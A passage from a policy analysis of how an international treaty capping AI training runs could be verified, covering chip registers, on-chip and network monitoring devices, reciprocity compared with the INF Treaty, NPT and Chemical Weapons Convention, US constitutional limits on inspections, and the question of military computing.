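Inspectors could check the log by rerunning a sample of the recorded jobs and comparing the results. The operator would have to hand over its code and data, so the rerun would need to take place in a computer centre that both sides trusted. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes that as "a tall order". The paper presents limits on the connections between chips as more promising. Engineers could give a group of 128 chips fast links to one another but only a slow link to the outside, fast enough to send text to users but too slow to join a large training run. Inspectors would verify the wiring without seeing the code.

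*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative) describes a way to check the computing work itself without revealing it. While a job runs, trusted hardware produces a cryptographic commitment, a short string that works like a fingerprint of the code and data. The operator later sends the code and data, encrypted, to a neutral data centre that the parties have built and secured together. Computers there confirm that the material matches the fingerprint, test it against the treaty's rules and release only the result. The other party can also keep its tests secret. The commitments could come from security features already in some AI chips, or from separate devices that record traffic on the operator's network.

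Each party would have to let the other inspect all the hardware in the relevant data centres and monitor it continuously afterwards. Harack and colleagues judge that governments could not verify rules on data-centre computing today but could do so after five years of serious effort. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that the mechanisms a treaty needs most are the least mature. It reports, for instance, that software can recognise AI training with 95 per cent accuracy from measurements such as power use and network traffic, but only where the cloud provider cooperates. Nobody has systematically tested such software against an operator who disguises the work, and a treaty between rivals would have to handle that case.

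### Chips already in use

A treaty would have to settle how its rules apply to chips already in data centres, because those chips could be used to break any limit on the day it took effect. The Chip Security Act arguably leaves this question open. Aarne and Petrie propose a census based on manufacturers' sales records and government registers. They would set a low threshold for registration, since a register is cheap to keep and would let governments add stricter checks later. They also propose recalling some of the registered chips to fit them with new security devices. Consumer graphics cards could probably stay exempt as long as nobody stockpiled them.

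The proposed device is a "flexible hardware-enabled guarantee", or flexHEG. A second processor, sealed in a tamper-resistant case with the AI chip, would monitor the chip's work and produce claims about it that outsiders could verify. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then add it to existing chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a slower schedule for on-chip mechanisms in general, with development taking 18 months to four years and another four years passing before enough chips carried them. Harack and colleagues think the separate network devices might take only months to build and install.

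On any of these schedules, a treaty would depend mostly on human inspectors, cameras and equipment outside the chip in its first years. Export control is less affected by this problem, because a government can wait for the next generation of chips and accept that earlier chips will not be covered. Even a thorough census would leave some doubt, as Aarne and Petrie admit, since a government could press companies to falsify records and keep a secret data centre of its own.

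### Targeted and comprehensive deployment

Aarne and Petrie call a deployment targeted if the mechanisms go only on chips that cause particular concern, such as those in the laboratories that train the most powerful models. A comprehensive deployment would put them on all new AI chips for data centres.

Suppose the United States and China each equipped three data centres for verification, and nearly all the work done there was verified. Each country could then be confident that no large forbidden run had taken place at the other's three sites. But it would have learned nothing about the other's remaining data centres, and a government that wanted to break the treaty would use one of those. Adding a mechanism that blocked forbidden work would hardly help, because the violator could still move the work to chips that lacked the mechanism.

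Inspectors could learn more from targeted checks by matching every model that companies release to a training run they have verified. If all the models match, none of them came from a secret run. Aarne and Petrie suggest that governments might settle for this, because few companies would spend enormous sums on a model they could not sell. That argument is reasonable for companies that plan to sell their models, but it fails for a model that a company or an intelligence agency trains for its own use.

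Comprehensive deployment closes much of this gap by leaving too few unmonitored chips for a large training run. Most owners would then have to prove very little, perhaps only that their work did not involve AI or was small in scale. But verification alone cannot stop an owner from removing chips and refusing to answer questions about them. A government could let some of its chips "go missing", in Aarne and Petrie's phrase, and send them to a secret site. This excuse would be believable only if chips regularly disappeared for other reasons, as they do now. Epoch AI's median estimate is that chips smuggled to China make up about 3 per cent of the world's AI computing power. Better export enforcement would therefore make this violation harder to explain away.

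An export-only mandate is a targeted deployment that selects chips by location. It might work very well for a government that worries about who holds its chips abroad. But it has a serious defect for a treaty partner, because it leaves out the country with the most computing power.

### How much an export-only rule could cover

Using Epoch AI's data, Koopmanschap and Barten count 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. They link 15.7 million of these to a named company. Another 1.1 million belong to Chinese owners as a group, and about 3.4 million to smaller companies and unknown buyers. They expect that further work would identify most of the rest, leaving perhaps a million chips unaccounted for.

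These figures do not show where the chips are. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* records ownership, so a chip that Microsoft runs in Malaysia counts as Microsoft's. Customs records are a better guide to location, because nearly all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan for packaging. On that basis, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimated in October 2026 that 72 per cent of the AI computing power added since 2022 had ended up in the United States. About 10 per cent had gone to China, including chips made there. The most that an export-only rule could cover is therefore:

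100% − 72% = 28% of the world's AI computing power

Part of that 28 per cent is out of reach in practice. American law cannot require a mechanism on chips that Huawei designs and sells in China, and smugglers will not submit their chips for checks. Excluding China lowers the figure to about 18 per cent. The actual maximum is between the two figures and depends on how many American chips China buys legally.

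If chips abroad were as powerful on average as those in the United States, 28 per cent of the total would be about 5.7 million chips. The actual number is probably higher, because many of China's chips are weak. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the same estimates, gives China 18 per cent of the world's AI chips by number but only 10 per cent of the computing power. The 18 per cent figure is hard to reconcile with the ownership data, in which China's 1.1 million chips would be less than 6 per cent of the total. The two datasets evidently count different things, so the share of computing power is the safer measure.

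*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) examined 500 large systems and found that the United States had about 75 per cent of their combined performance and China 15 per cent. The American share appears to be rising. 何 reports that 78 per cent of the computing power added in the first half of 2026 went to the United States, so an export rule would cover at most 22 per cent of new capacity. At the current pace of growth, new capacity will soon exceed the old, and the count of 20.2 million chips is already too low.

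All these percentages assume a rule that reaches every American chip abroad. If the rule covered only future exports, the percentages would start near zero and rise as companies replaced their hardware. A treaty based on the export system would still require building most of its verification from scratch, inside the United States.

### Four meanings of reciprocity

Governments that demand "reciprocal" checks can mean at least four things. They may want the same rule, so that a duty on one party's data centres applies in the same words to the other's. They may want equal intrusion, with foreign inspectors visiting each side as often and seeing as much. They may want an equal burden, with each side losing as much money, time and opportunity by complying. Or they may want equal control, with the same say in designing and changing the checks and the same access to the results.

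One treaty could satisfy all four demands if the two parties had similar numbers of chips and made them independently. The United States has about seven times as much AI computing power as China, so the demands conflict. In a simplified case, the United States has 700 covered data centres, China has 100, and inspectors must visit every site once a year. The rule is the same for both, but Chinese inspectors would make 700 visits a year and American inspectors only 100. American companies would complain that they were bearing most of the intrusion.

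The negotiators might respond by allowing each side 100 visits. The intrusion would then be equal, but China would have good reason to call the arrangement one-sided, because American inspectors could visit every Chinese site each year while Chinese inspectors could visit only one American site in seven. Suppose each country had a single site breaking the treaty, and a visit always exposed the violation. With random visits, China would have only a 14 per cent chance of finding the American site in any year, while the United States would be certain to find the Chinese one.

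The imbalance in the number of sites may be greater than in this example. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 5,427 data centres in the United States, more than ten times as many as in any other country. That figure includes many sites that do no AI work, so it only roughly indicates how many a treaty would cover.

Burden is harder to compare because it depends on the measure. At $100,000 a visit, the first rule would cost American operators $70 million a year and Chinese operators $10 million, but the cost per site would be the same. A few firms would pay most of the American bill. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Inspection fees would matter little to companies of that size. The ban would cost them far more, because a country with seven times the computing power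 gives up more when everyone has to stop at 10²⁴ operations. A party that is behind loses less and may even gain, because the treaty stops the leader from moving further ahead.

Equal control would be the hardest to provide. Nvidia's chips provide more than 60 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, according to Stanford HAI. If the parties used the security features in those chips, China would have to worry about hidden backdoors in its own data centres as well as in American ones. Harack and colleagues point out that nobody can verify the entire structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it.

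Aarne and Petrie consider several solutions. An international group could examine an existing design and demand a reason for every choice in it, or the parties could create a new one together. If they trusted each other too little for that, each could supply its own security processor, and the device would lock whenever the two gave different outputs. If one side then used a secret weakness in its own processor, the other processor would expose it. The duplication might raise the cost of security from about 5 per cent to 10 per cent of the chip's cost. The two processors would still need a sealed case that both sides trusted, perhaps two nested cases, one from each side.

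The separate network devices that Harack and colleagues describe might be easier to share. They do not need the most advanced manufacturing, so the parties could produce them together in an older factory. They are less elegant than a feature built into the AI chip, but they may be better for a treaty because both governments can watch them being made.

### The missile plants at Votkinsk and in Utah

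The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. Both sides accepted the same rule, but the Soviet Union had to destroy 1,846 missiles, more than twice the 846 the United States had to destroy.

The treaty gave each side the right to station inspectors permanently at the gates of one of the other's missile plants. The Americans went to a factory in Votkinsk, east of Moscow, that assembled the SS-25, an intercontinental missile the treaty allowed. One stage of the SS-25 looked very much like a stage of the banned SS-20, so the inspectors had to make sure that no SS-20s were leaving among the SS-25s. They measured vehicles large enough to carry a missile, and later X-rayed the missile canisters.

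The United States had no plant that posed the same problem, so the treaty substituted a former production site. Soviet inspectors went to a factory at Magna, Utah, that had made rocket motors for the banned Pershing II. The technical case for monitoring Magna was weaker than the case for Votkinsk, but including it meant that each superpower had foreign inspectors living beside one of its missile factories. The right to monitor these sites lasted 13 years. The treaty also gave both sides the same number of short-notice inspections per year at other sites.

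The INF Treaty was acceptable to both sides partly because it removed the weapons each feared. The Pershing II could reach Soviet territory from West Germany in minutes, and the SS-20 threatened all of Western Europe. A total ban also simplified inspection, because finding a single banned missile proved a violation. Harack and colleagues credit new verification methods with making such agreements politically realistic.

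Inspectors under an AI treaty could rarely identify a violation by looking at a chip, because a chip doing forbidden work looks the same as a legal one and its owner can switch between uses in minutes. The closest parallel is Votkinsk, where inspectors had to tell a legal missile from an illegal one without learning all the secrets of the legal one. They measured a few features that distinguished the two. Limits on the links between chips would work in a similar way, since inspectors can check a physical property that training needs without looking at the code.

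Matching inspections did not make the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty permanent. The United States withdrew in August 2019 after accusing Russia of deploying a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied. Equal duties had also become less attractive to the United States because, as American officials complained, China had never joined and was free to build missiles of the same range.

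### The Non-Proliferation Treaty's exchange

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, openly gives its parties different duties. It defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967. The United States, Russia, Britain, France and China meet this definition. These five may keep their weapons for the time being but must not help others acquire them. All other parties promise never to acquire any and must let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect their civil nuclear material. The treaty does not require inspections of the five, although all of them later opened some civil sites voluntarily.

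| Meaning of reciprocity | INF Treaty | NPT |
|---|---|---|
| Same rule | Yes | No; only non-nuclear states renounce the weapons |
| Equal intrusion | Very nearly | No; inspection is compulsory only for non-nuclear states |
| Equal burden | No; the Soviet Union destroyed more missiles | No |
| Equal control | Yes; each side sent its own inspectors | Partly; an international agency inspects, but the nuclear powers have great influence in it |

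Almost every country has nevertheless joined the NPT. Non-nuclear states gained some assurance that their neighbours were not building bombs, which for many of them was worth more than a bomb of their own. The treaty also promised them access to civil nuclear technology and committed the nuclear powers to negotiate towards disarmament. Several of the richer non-nuclear states already had American or Soviet protection.

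The exchange in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has lasted more than half a century, but it has caused resentment. India refused to join because it considered the treaty discriminatory, and later built nuclear weapons. The promise of disarmament had no deadline and no inspectors, and many governments believe that the nuclear powers have not kept it. In 2017, 122 states voted for a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons. An AI treaty that let a few countries train the largest models in return for a future benefit to everyone else would draw the same complaint, unless it stated when the benefit was due and how its delivery would be checked.

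Some AI proposals borrow from the NPT. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* mentions a proposed "Secure Chips Agreement" modeled on the treaty, and Aarne and Petrie imagine members following common safety rules while restricting the spread of dangerous capabilities to non-members. This arrangement could suit relations between the main AI powers and countries with few chips. It would help less between the United States and China, because the NPT does not provide for one nuclear power to inspect another. The United States and the Soviet Union had to negotiate such inspections separately, as they did in the INF Treaty.

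### Identical duties or a fair exchange

Neither treaty achieved equality in all four senses, so an AI treaty probably does not need it either. Equal burden seems the easiest to give up. The Soviet Union accepted a much larger share of the destruction, and most of the world accepted a permanent ban on weapons that five countries kept. In each case, the side with the heavier burden received something it valued in return.

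The two main parties to an AI treaty would probably want different promises. Aarne and Petrie expect a country that is behind to want guarantees about the balance of power, such as a cap on computing, a share in the best models or a veto over larger training runs. The leader would prefer to promise only that its AI would not threaten others' security, for example by undermining their nuclear deterrents, and to keep its advantage in everything else. A cap on computing would be easier to verify than this narrower promise, which may require monitoring a country's whole research system because nobody can list in advance all the technologies that might defeat a nuclear deterrent. A leader that wanted to give up less of its advantage might therefore have to accept more intrusive inspections.

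The duty to be inspected leaves less room for trading. Harack and colleagues observe that states often will not bind themselves unless their counterparts are "similarly bound", and a state cannot know that without evidence. Each side needs a similar chance of catching a serious violation by the other. In the simplified case above, China would need to make many more visits than the United States, or have a mechanism that covered all 700 American sites. The treaty could still be fair in this sense if the number of visits differed widely.

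Control over the mechanism looks like the hardest of the four for rivals to negotiate. If one government could secretly falsify the readings, the other would gain nothing from having the same rule or the same number of visits. A smaller country that already depends on American chips and protection might accept an American design in exchange for more chips, but China has its own chip industry and much less reason to trust an American design.

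The Chip Security Act is unequal in all four senses, which is not unusual for an export control. The recommendations it requires on relaxing controls could start an exchange. But so far the Act promises foreign buyers no particular benefit for accepting the checks, and it gives other governments no means of checking the United States. Koopmanschap and Barten do not resolve this second problem for treaties either, because their analysis does not cover how the United States and China would verify each other's domestic enforcement.

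## Whether the United States would accept checks on commercial data centres

American companies own most of the data centres that an AI treaty would cover, so the United States could hardly join one without the cooperation of those companies and Congress. Both could plausibly refuse. Inspectors or monitoring devices could expose trade secrets and model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who copied the weights would have the model. The devices could also give hackers a new way in. The United States has the most computing power, so it would carry most of the burden, and its Constitution restricts searches of private property. These objections are much stronger against some checks than against others.

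### Trade secrets and model weights

A check can leak only what it sends out of the building or shows to an inspector. A signal-timing check sends out a signed reply of perhaps a hundred bytes. A trillion-parameter model, stored at two bytes per parameter, takes up two terabytes. If someone hid a piece of the model in every reply, and the chip replied once a minute, copying the whole model would take about 38,000 years. The register behind the check reveals more, because it shows how many chips a company has and where it is adding them. Cloud companies keep such figures from one another, but regulators in many industries hold similar figures in confidence.

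Checks on the work itself are riskier, because an inspector who reruns a training job needs the code and data, and may need the weights. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) argues that "privacy-preserving" computing can produce the result without showing the inspector any of this. If an American laboratory had to prove that a training run stayed below 10²⁴ operations, for example, both governments would agree on a short program that added up the operations. Their experts would read every line to confirm what the program would keep and send, a check that is impossible with a human inspector, who may remember a diagram on a wall. The laboratory would then run the program on its private records inside a protected part of its own chips. Chinese officials would receive only a yes or no, with cryptographic proof that the agreed program had produced it.

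The non-profit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and the American AI company Anthropic have demonstrated part of this. Each had data it did not want to reveal, and they showed how to inspect code together and then run it on private data from several organisations. Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips already support confidential computing, the underlying technique. Harack thinks companies and regulators could use the approach at scale today.

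Those partners had no reason to attack one another, though. Harack considers confidential computing probably good enough for commercial models but not for state secrets, because its designers did not plan for an attack by a great power. It probably isn't good enough for the most advanced commercial models either. Their weights are extremely valuable, and a treaty with China would involve one of the few states able to break the protection. For the most sensitive work, Harack proposes the fingerprints and neutral data centre described earlier, which would take years to build. Until then, protecting trade secrets is a weak reason to refuse the counting and locating of chips, but a fairly strong reason to refuse Chinese tests on an American company's best model.

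Companies might also want the technology for their own reasons. Outside evaluators can usually only question a model and read its answers. With confidential computing, a company could let them test its training data or weights without giving them a copy. Harack expects that one set of checks could also satisfy several regulators and so lower compliance costs.

### Security weaknesses

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, an American non-profit, opposed the 2025 version of the Chip Security Act partly because manufacturers would sell the same chips in the United States. An attacker who found a flaw in the location mechanism might learn where the American government or a power company kept its chips. If the mechanism could also disable a chip, the attacker might shut down equipment that lives depend on. Older chips could still have the flaw long after manufacturers fixed it in newer models.

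This argument is strong against a remote kill switch, but a location check does not need one and the June 2026 text does not require one. It is a weak argument for exempting American data centres, because if Nvidia puts the same firmware in every chip, any flaw introduced by the export mandate will also be in chips in Virginia, whether or not their owners have to report. A domestic duty to report would add some risk, because chips that now sit behind a firewall would have to answer messages from outside. The owner could route these messages through a single guarded server, but this would lengthen the delay and make the location reading less precise.

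The Center's historical example is the Clipper chip, which the National Security Agency developed in 1993 to encrypt communications while keeping a way in for the government. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a serious flaw that let users shut the government out, and only one commercial phone ever used the chip. The chip attached a data field to each call so that investigators could recover the key, and it protected this field with a 16-bit checksum. The checksum had only 65,536 possible values, so a user could keep trying forged fields until one passed. The Center describes the flaw as allowing unauthorised access through the government's back door, but Clipper is better evidence that people can evade a mandatory mechanism than that outsiders can get in through it, and evasion would be more damaging to a treaty.

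*The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), identifies a related gap in the bill. The Commerce Secretary would have to ensure that the mechanisms introduced no exploitable flaws, but the draft did not settle how to verify a chip's location after an attacker had broken into its protected area.

Google already tracks the location of its in-house AI chips across its data centres for security, two people with direct knowledge of its operations told Reuters. Google did not respond to Reuters' request for comment. Tracking one's own chips is easier to accept than reporting them to a government, but Google's practice suggests that tracking is neither impractical nor especially dangerous.

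### The burden on the leading country

Many people in Washington see AI as a race that the United States is winning. David Feith, a former National Security Council official, stressed in his *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs* (2026) that export controls are important for preserving American technological, economic and security advantages. Tim Scott, the committee's chairman, said on 3 December that losing the race "is not an option", according to Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026). People who think this way have little reason to accept a rule that would burden the United States more than its rival.

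The checks themselves would cost very little. If a domestic network of landmark servers cost $12.5 million a year, the top of Avellar and Grunewald's range, and the United States had 72 per cent of the world's roughly 20 million frontier chips, the servers would cost less than a dollar per chip per year. Transformer reports that a trial on H100 chips used Google's ordinary cloud servers as landmarks, so the real cost could be lower.

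A cap on training would be far more expensive, because a company that had bought a hundred thousand chips to train one model could no longer use them that way. But this is an objection to the cap, not to verifying it. If the United States had already agreed to a cap, it would probably gain from verification, because violations are harder to hide in America, where companies face lawsuits, a free press and employees who can change jobs and talk. Without inspections, the cap might bind American companies while leaving Chinese ones free to cheat, and China is unlikely to admit inspectors if the United States refuses them. Harack makes a similar argument about competing firms, which need evidence that their rivals are not secretly breaking a safety rule for commercial advantage.

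### Searches and the Constitution

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches of businesses as well as homes. A treaty cannot override this protection, since the Supreme Court held in *Reid v. Covert* (1957) that international agreements are subject to the Constitution. If the owner of a data centre refused to admit inspectors, the government would normally need a warrant.

That warrant need not be hard to get. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), a case about workplace safety inspections, the Court allowed judges to issue warrants without evidence that a particular company had broken the law. The inspectors only had to show that they had chosen the site under a general, neutral plan. Random visits to registered data centres would fit this rule well, but a challenge inspection would not, because a foreign government would be singling out one site on suspicion, perhaps based on intelligence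 it did not want to show an American judge.

The Supreme Court allows inspections without a warrant in a few closely regulated industries. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), it listed only four (alcohol sales, gun dealing, mining and car scrapyards) and declined to add hotels. Data centres have a much shorter history of regulation and would probably not qualify. Under the same decision, a business must be able to contest a demand for its records before being penalised, so a treaty's register would need a quick appeal procedure.

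It is less clear how the courts would treat a chip that continuously reports on itself. In *United States v. Jones* (2012), the Supreme Court ruled that police carried out a search when they attached a GPS tracker to a suspect's car. A company could argue that a compulsory monitoring device is also a search. The government would reply that *Jones* involved a criminal investigation, whereas a treaty device would apply to every owner and record only what the treaty needed.

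The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for property it takes. The Supreme Court ruled in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can be property, and that the government may owe compensation if it discloses secrets it had promised to keep. These cases would make some inspections slower and leaks more expensive, but none of them prohibits inspection itself.

### What industry has said about the export bill

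The chipmakers' main lobby, the Semiconductor Industry Association, opposed the Chip Security Act on 3 March 2026, three weeks before the House committee approved the bill. SIA (2026) rejected blanket mandates for "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" mechanisms on chips and warned that hasty legislation could undermine global trust in American semiconductors. The statement applies less well to the bill's June version, which lets Commerce accept audits and attestations that require no new mechanism on the chip.

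Nvidia belongs to the association, but its representatives apparently said something different in private. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois who cosponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review that when technical safeguards came up, Nvidia's reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this". He added that the company "never put anything in writing". The magazine published his account on 12 November 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026). Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm Foster's account.

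Foster has an interest in showing that his bill is workable, and nobody else has confirmed the conversations, but his account is believable. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, quotes Nvidia as having called software-based location verification "technically feasible to develop", and points to working prototypes on H100 chips. The Action Fund also complains of a "Catch-22" because trade associations want the technology validated at global scale before Congress requires anyone to deploy it. Nvidia could consider location verification feasible and still oppose it, and Foster says he did not ask why the company was not adopting tracking voluntarily.

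Nvidia has quickly changed its public position under political pressure. In October it told MIT Technology Review that governments and journalists had found only "insignificant diversion" of controlled products. On 30 November it announced the Fleet Intelligence requirement, and it now presents the software as a tool for BIS audits. Three days after the announcement, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

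Industry is also divided. Six companies wrote to congressional leaders in support of the bill, according to NBC News' *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*. They argued that better verification would increase sales, speed up export approvals and open new markets.

A domestic rule would offer none of those rewards, since a company in Virginia needs no export approval to use its own chips, and that is a reason to expect more resistance at home. But the association's warning about foreign customers' trust would be much less persuasive, and those customers might even be reassured if American owners had to accept the same checks. The industry's response to the export bill is also a poor guide because the association represents companies that design and make chips, while most of the work under a treaty would fall on the cloud companies and AI laboratories that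 use them.

### The nuclear safeguards offer

The United States has already opened parts of two civilian industries to international inspectors. The earlier case, the nuclear industry, began during the negotiation of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. West Germany, Japan and other industrial countries without nuclear weapons complained that inspections would cost their nuclear companies money and expose their technology, while American competitors would face neither problem. On 2 December 1967 President Lyndon Johnson offered to let the IAEA inspect all nuclear activities in the United States except those with direct significance for national security. He said his country was not asking others to accept safeguards that it would refuse itself.

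The agreement implementing this offer took effect only in December 1980. The United States gives the agency a list of eligible facilities and can remove facilities from it. The agency chooses which of them to inspect, but must take into account the need to treat similar American companies alike. An attached protocol lets the agency ask other plants on the list for design information and accounts of their nuclear material, without routinely inspecting them.

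The list has typically contained between 200 and 300 facilities. The agency began in 1981 by inspecting two power reactors and a fuel factory, and it has never inspected more than a small fraction of the list at one time. By the 2010s it was regularly inspecting only one site, a plutonium store at Savannah River in South Carolina. Its budget was limited, and it had little to look for because a country that may legally own nuclear weapons has no need to divert fuel from a power station to make them.

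Johnson's offer therefore answered the complaint about unequal treatment while placing almost no burden on American industry. A similar offer on data centres might persuade countries with few AI chips that the United States was not exempting itself. It would not satisfy China under a treaty that capped both countries' training runs. The IAEA could settle for inspecting one American site in 200 because the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not forbid what the United States might have been doing at the others, whereas a single uninspected data centre could be used to exceed a cap on training runs.

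### Inspections of American chemical plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is a closer parallel because it imposes the same ban on every member. Factories that make pesticides, plastics or dyes may use chemicals that also go into weapons, so international inspectors visit commercial plants. The Senate approved the convention in April 1997 by 74 votes to 26, seven more than the required two-thirds.

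The chemical industry supported the convention. Its main lobby, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, had helped design the rules on confidential information. The convention also restricts trade in certain chemicals with non-members, and the association estimated that American companies could lose $600 million a year in sales if the United States stayed out. AI companies have no comparable reason to support inspections, though an AI treaty could give them one by limiting sales of chips or cloud computing to countries that stayed out.

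Congress then limited the inspectors' powers. The Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998 lets the President refuse an inspection that may threaten national security, although the convention gives members no right to refuse a challenge inspection. The convention also allows samples to be sent to laboratories abroad, but the Act forbids this for samples collected in the United States. Without the owner's consent, a routine inspection needs an administrative warrant of the kind the Court approved in *Barlow's*, and a challenge inspection needs a criminal warrant based on probable cause. Companies gained the right to sue the American government if inspectors caused them losses, for example by leaking their secrets.

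Inspections of American plants began in May 2000, three years after the convention took effect. The convention limits how many a country must receive each year in the two broadest categories of plant:

annual inspections ≤ 3 + 5% of declared sites, up to a maximum of 20

In a country with several hundred such sites, inspectors therefore visit only a few each year. In the convention's first 25 years, no member requested a challenge inspection, so no president had to decide whether to refuse one.

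This is fairly good evidence that the United States can accept foreign inspectors in a competitive industry full of trade secrets. The same terms would work less well for AI. In the simplified case used earlier, with 700 American data centres and 100 Chinese ones, the formula would allow 20 visits a year in the United States and eight in China. If inspectors chose sites at random, they would have about a 3 per cent chance of visiting any given American site in a year and an 8 per cent chance for a Chinese one. A prohibited training run may last only a few months, so a treaty with so few visits would have to rely on monitoring equipment. The ban on exporting samples would also cause problems if Congress applied it to the encrypted records that a neutral data centre needs.

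The United States has also turned down inspections of a similar industry. In July 2001 it rejected a draft protocol that would have added declarations and visits to the Biological Weapons Convention. American officials said the protocol would endanger national security and confidential business information without catching determined violators. The American drug industry had also been much less supportive of the protocol than the chemical industry had been of the Chemical Weapons Convention. For AI, doubts about effectiveness may be harder to overcome than concerns about trade secrets, because methods for checking chips' work have had little testing against operators who try to deceive inspectors.

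### Domestic compute reporting

For about 15 months, the federal government required American companies to report on their largest AI systems. President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023, used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the government demand information from industry. Companies had to report on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if it was trained mainly on biological sequence data. The required information included how they protected the model's weights and how it had performed in safety tests.

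The order also covered hardware. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster had to report its existence, location and total computing power. The threshold was 10²⁰ operations a second at peak speed, in a single data centre with fast internal connections:

10²⁰ ÷ 10¹⁵ = 100,000 H100s

BIS's new remote-access rule begins at about 760 H100s, so the domestic threshold was some 130 times higher. The two rules have different purposes, but the comparison gives an idea of how lightly the government treated its own industry.

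In September 2024 BIS proposed a regulation to turn these duties into quarterly reports. It expected no more than 15 companies to exceed the thresholds. The companies would have reported on themselves, with no inspectors or location checks. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and BIS never completed the regulation.

No general federal duty to declare large domestic clusters appears to have replaced the earlier federal reporting requirement. The Chip Security Act would not create one, because its requirements apply only when chips are exported. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, required developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state, but it did not create a register of chips. A president could try to revive the federal requirement under the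 Defense Production Act, which Congress must periodically renew.

The episode shows that a domestic register is administratively possible, at least for a few very large clusters. But a treaty partner would want more than an executive order, because one president created the duty without a vote in Congress and the next ended it within hours of taking office. A treaty approved by the Senate and backed by an implementing law would be harder to undo, although a president could still withdraw from it, as Trump did from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty.

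### Opinion in 2026

Officials in both parties now talk about supervising AI companies more closely, but mostly as a domestic matter. At the December hearing, Scott asked whether companies could hold America's most sensitive technology "without perpetual oversight". Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, went further. According to Hendrix's transcript, she called for reining in "unlimited development of artificial intelligence" and promised to fight for this in the next Congress. In their opening statements, neither senator proposed a role for foreign inspectors, and both were mainly concerned with keeping American chips out of Chinese hands.

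Foster's next bill may come closer to what a treaty would need. He plans to propose a licence for operating advanced AI chips, which a system would have to verify before a chip could connect. If this applied in the United States, it would go well beyond a location check, because a chip without a licence would not work. Washington could then show the domestic system's results to a treaty partner. But the bill would be much harder to pass, since the industry and its allies in Congress have so far kept any such requirement out of even the weaker export bill.

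Anthropic, an American laboratory, took part in checks on private data in a trial with the UK AI Security Institute. The trial is more informative about whether laboratories would accept checks than a general statement of support would be. However, Britain is a close ally, and the trial was voluntary. A laboratory that accepts this arrangement might still refuse checks by a Chinese institute, or ask its own government to act as an intermediary.

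Voters have become less friendly to the industry. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) summarises a report by MIT Technology Review that Silicon Valley's leaders badly misjudged the midterm elections by endorsing Trump's "Super Intelligence" agenda despite growing opposition to AI and data centres. Warren says the public has spoken "loudly in favor of aggressive action". This opposition could make it easier for Congress to impose checks that companies dislike. But someone who opposes a data centre because of its noise or its effect on electricity bills may also object to Chinese inspectors visiting it, and a campaign against a treaty would surely emphasise those inspectors.

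## Whether military and intelligence computing could be included

Armed forces and intelligence agencies also use AI chips, mostly in secret. A treaty that capped training runs could open their data centres to inspection, exempt them, or set a compromise between the two. Even a small exemption would cover enough chips for a very large training run, so this choice could determine whether the cap had any effect.

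### Where the military boundary lies

Chip ownership is a poor way for a treaty to define military computing. The supercomputer El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, simulates nuclear weapons but belongs to the Department of Energy. A definition that covered only Pentagon property would miss it. El Capitan has about 44,000 AMD processors, each roughly as fast as an H100 at 16-bit arithmetic. At 40 per cent of its peak speed, it could reach the 10²⁴-operation training limit in MIRI's draft treaty in about 16 hours.

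Private companies own much of the hardware that does secret government work. In December 2022 the Pentagon awarded Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle cloud contracts worth up to $9 billion in total, for data at every level of classification. All four are among the world's largest owners of AI chips. The most secret work runs in separate facilities not connected to the internet, which inspectors could treat as military sites. But sensitive unclassified work can share a building with ordinary customers' work. If one Pentagon contract exempted the whole building, much commercial computing would also escape inspection.

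A definition based on what a chip is used for would cover rented chips, but that use can change within minutes. A processor might analyze satellite photographs for the Pentagon in the morning and handle a bank's customer inquiries in the afternoon. Aarne and Petrie think that intelligence agencies could often find the important military sites, but that some dangerous uses would need no distinctive building. The chip itself would be little help because, they point out, it could hardly detect whether it was steering a drone, let alone whether the drone was dropping parcels or bombs.

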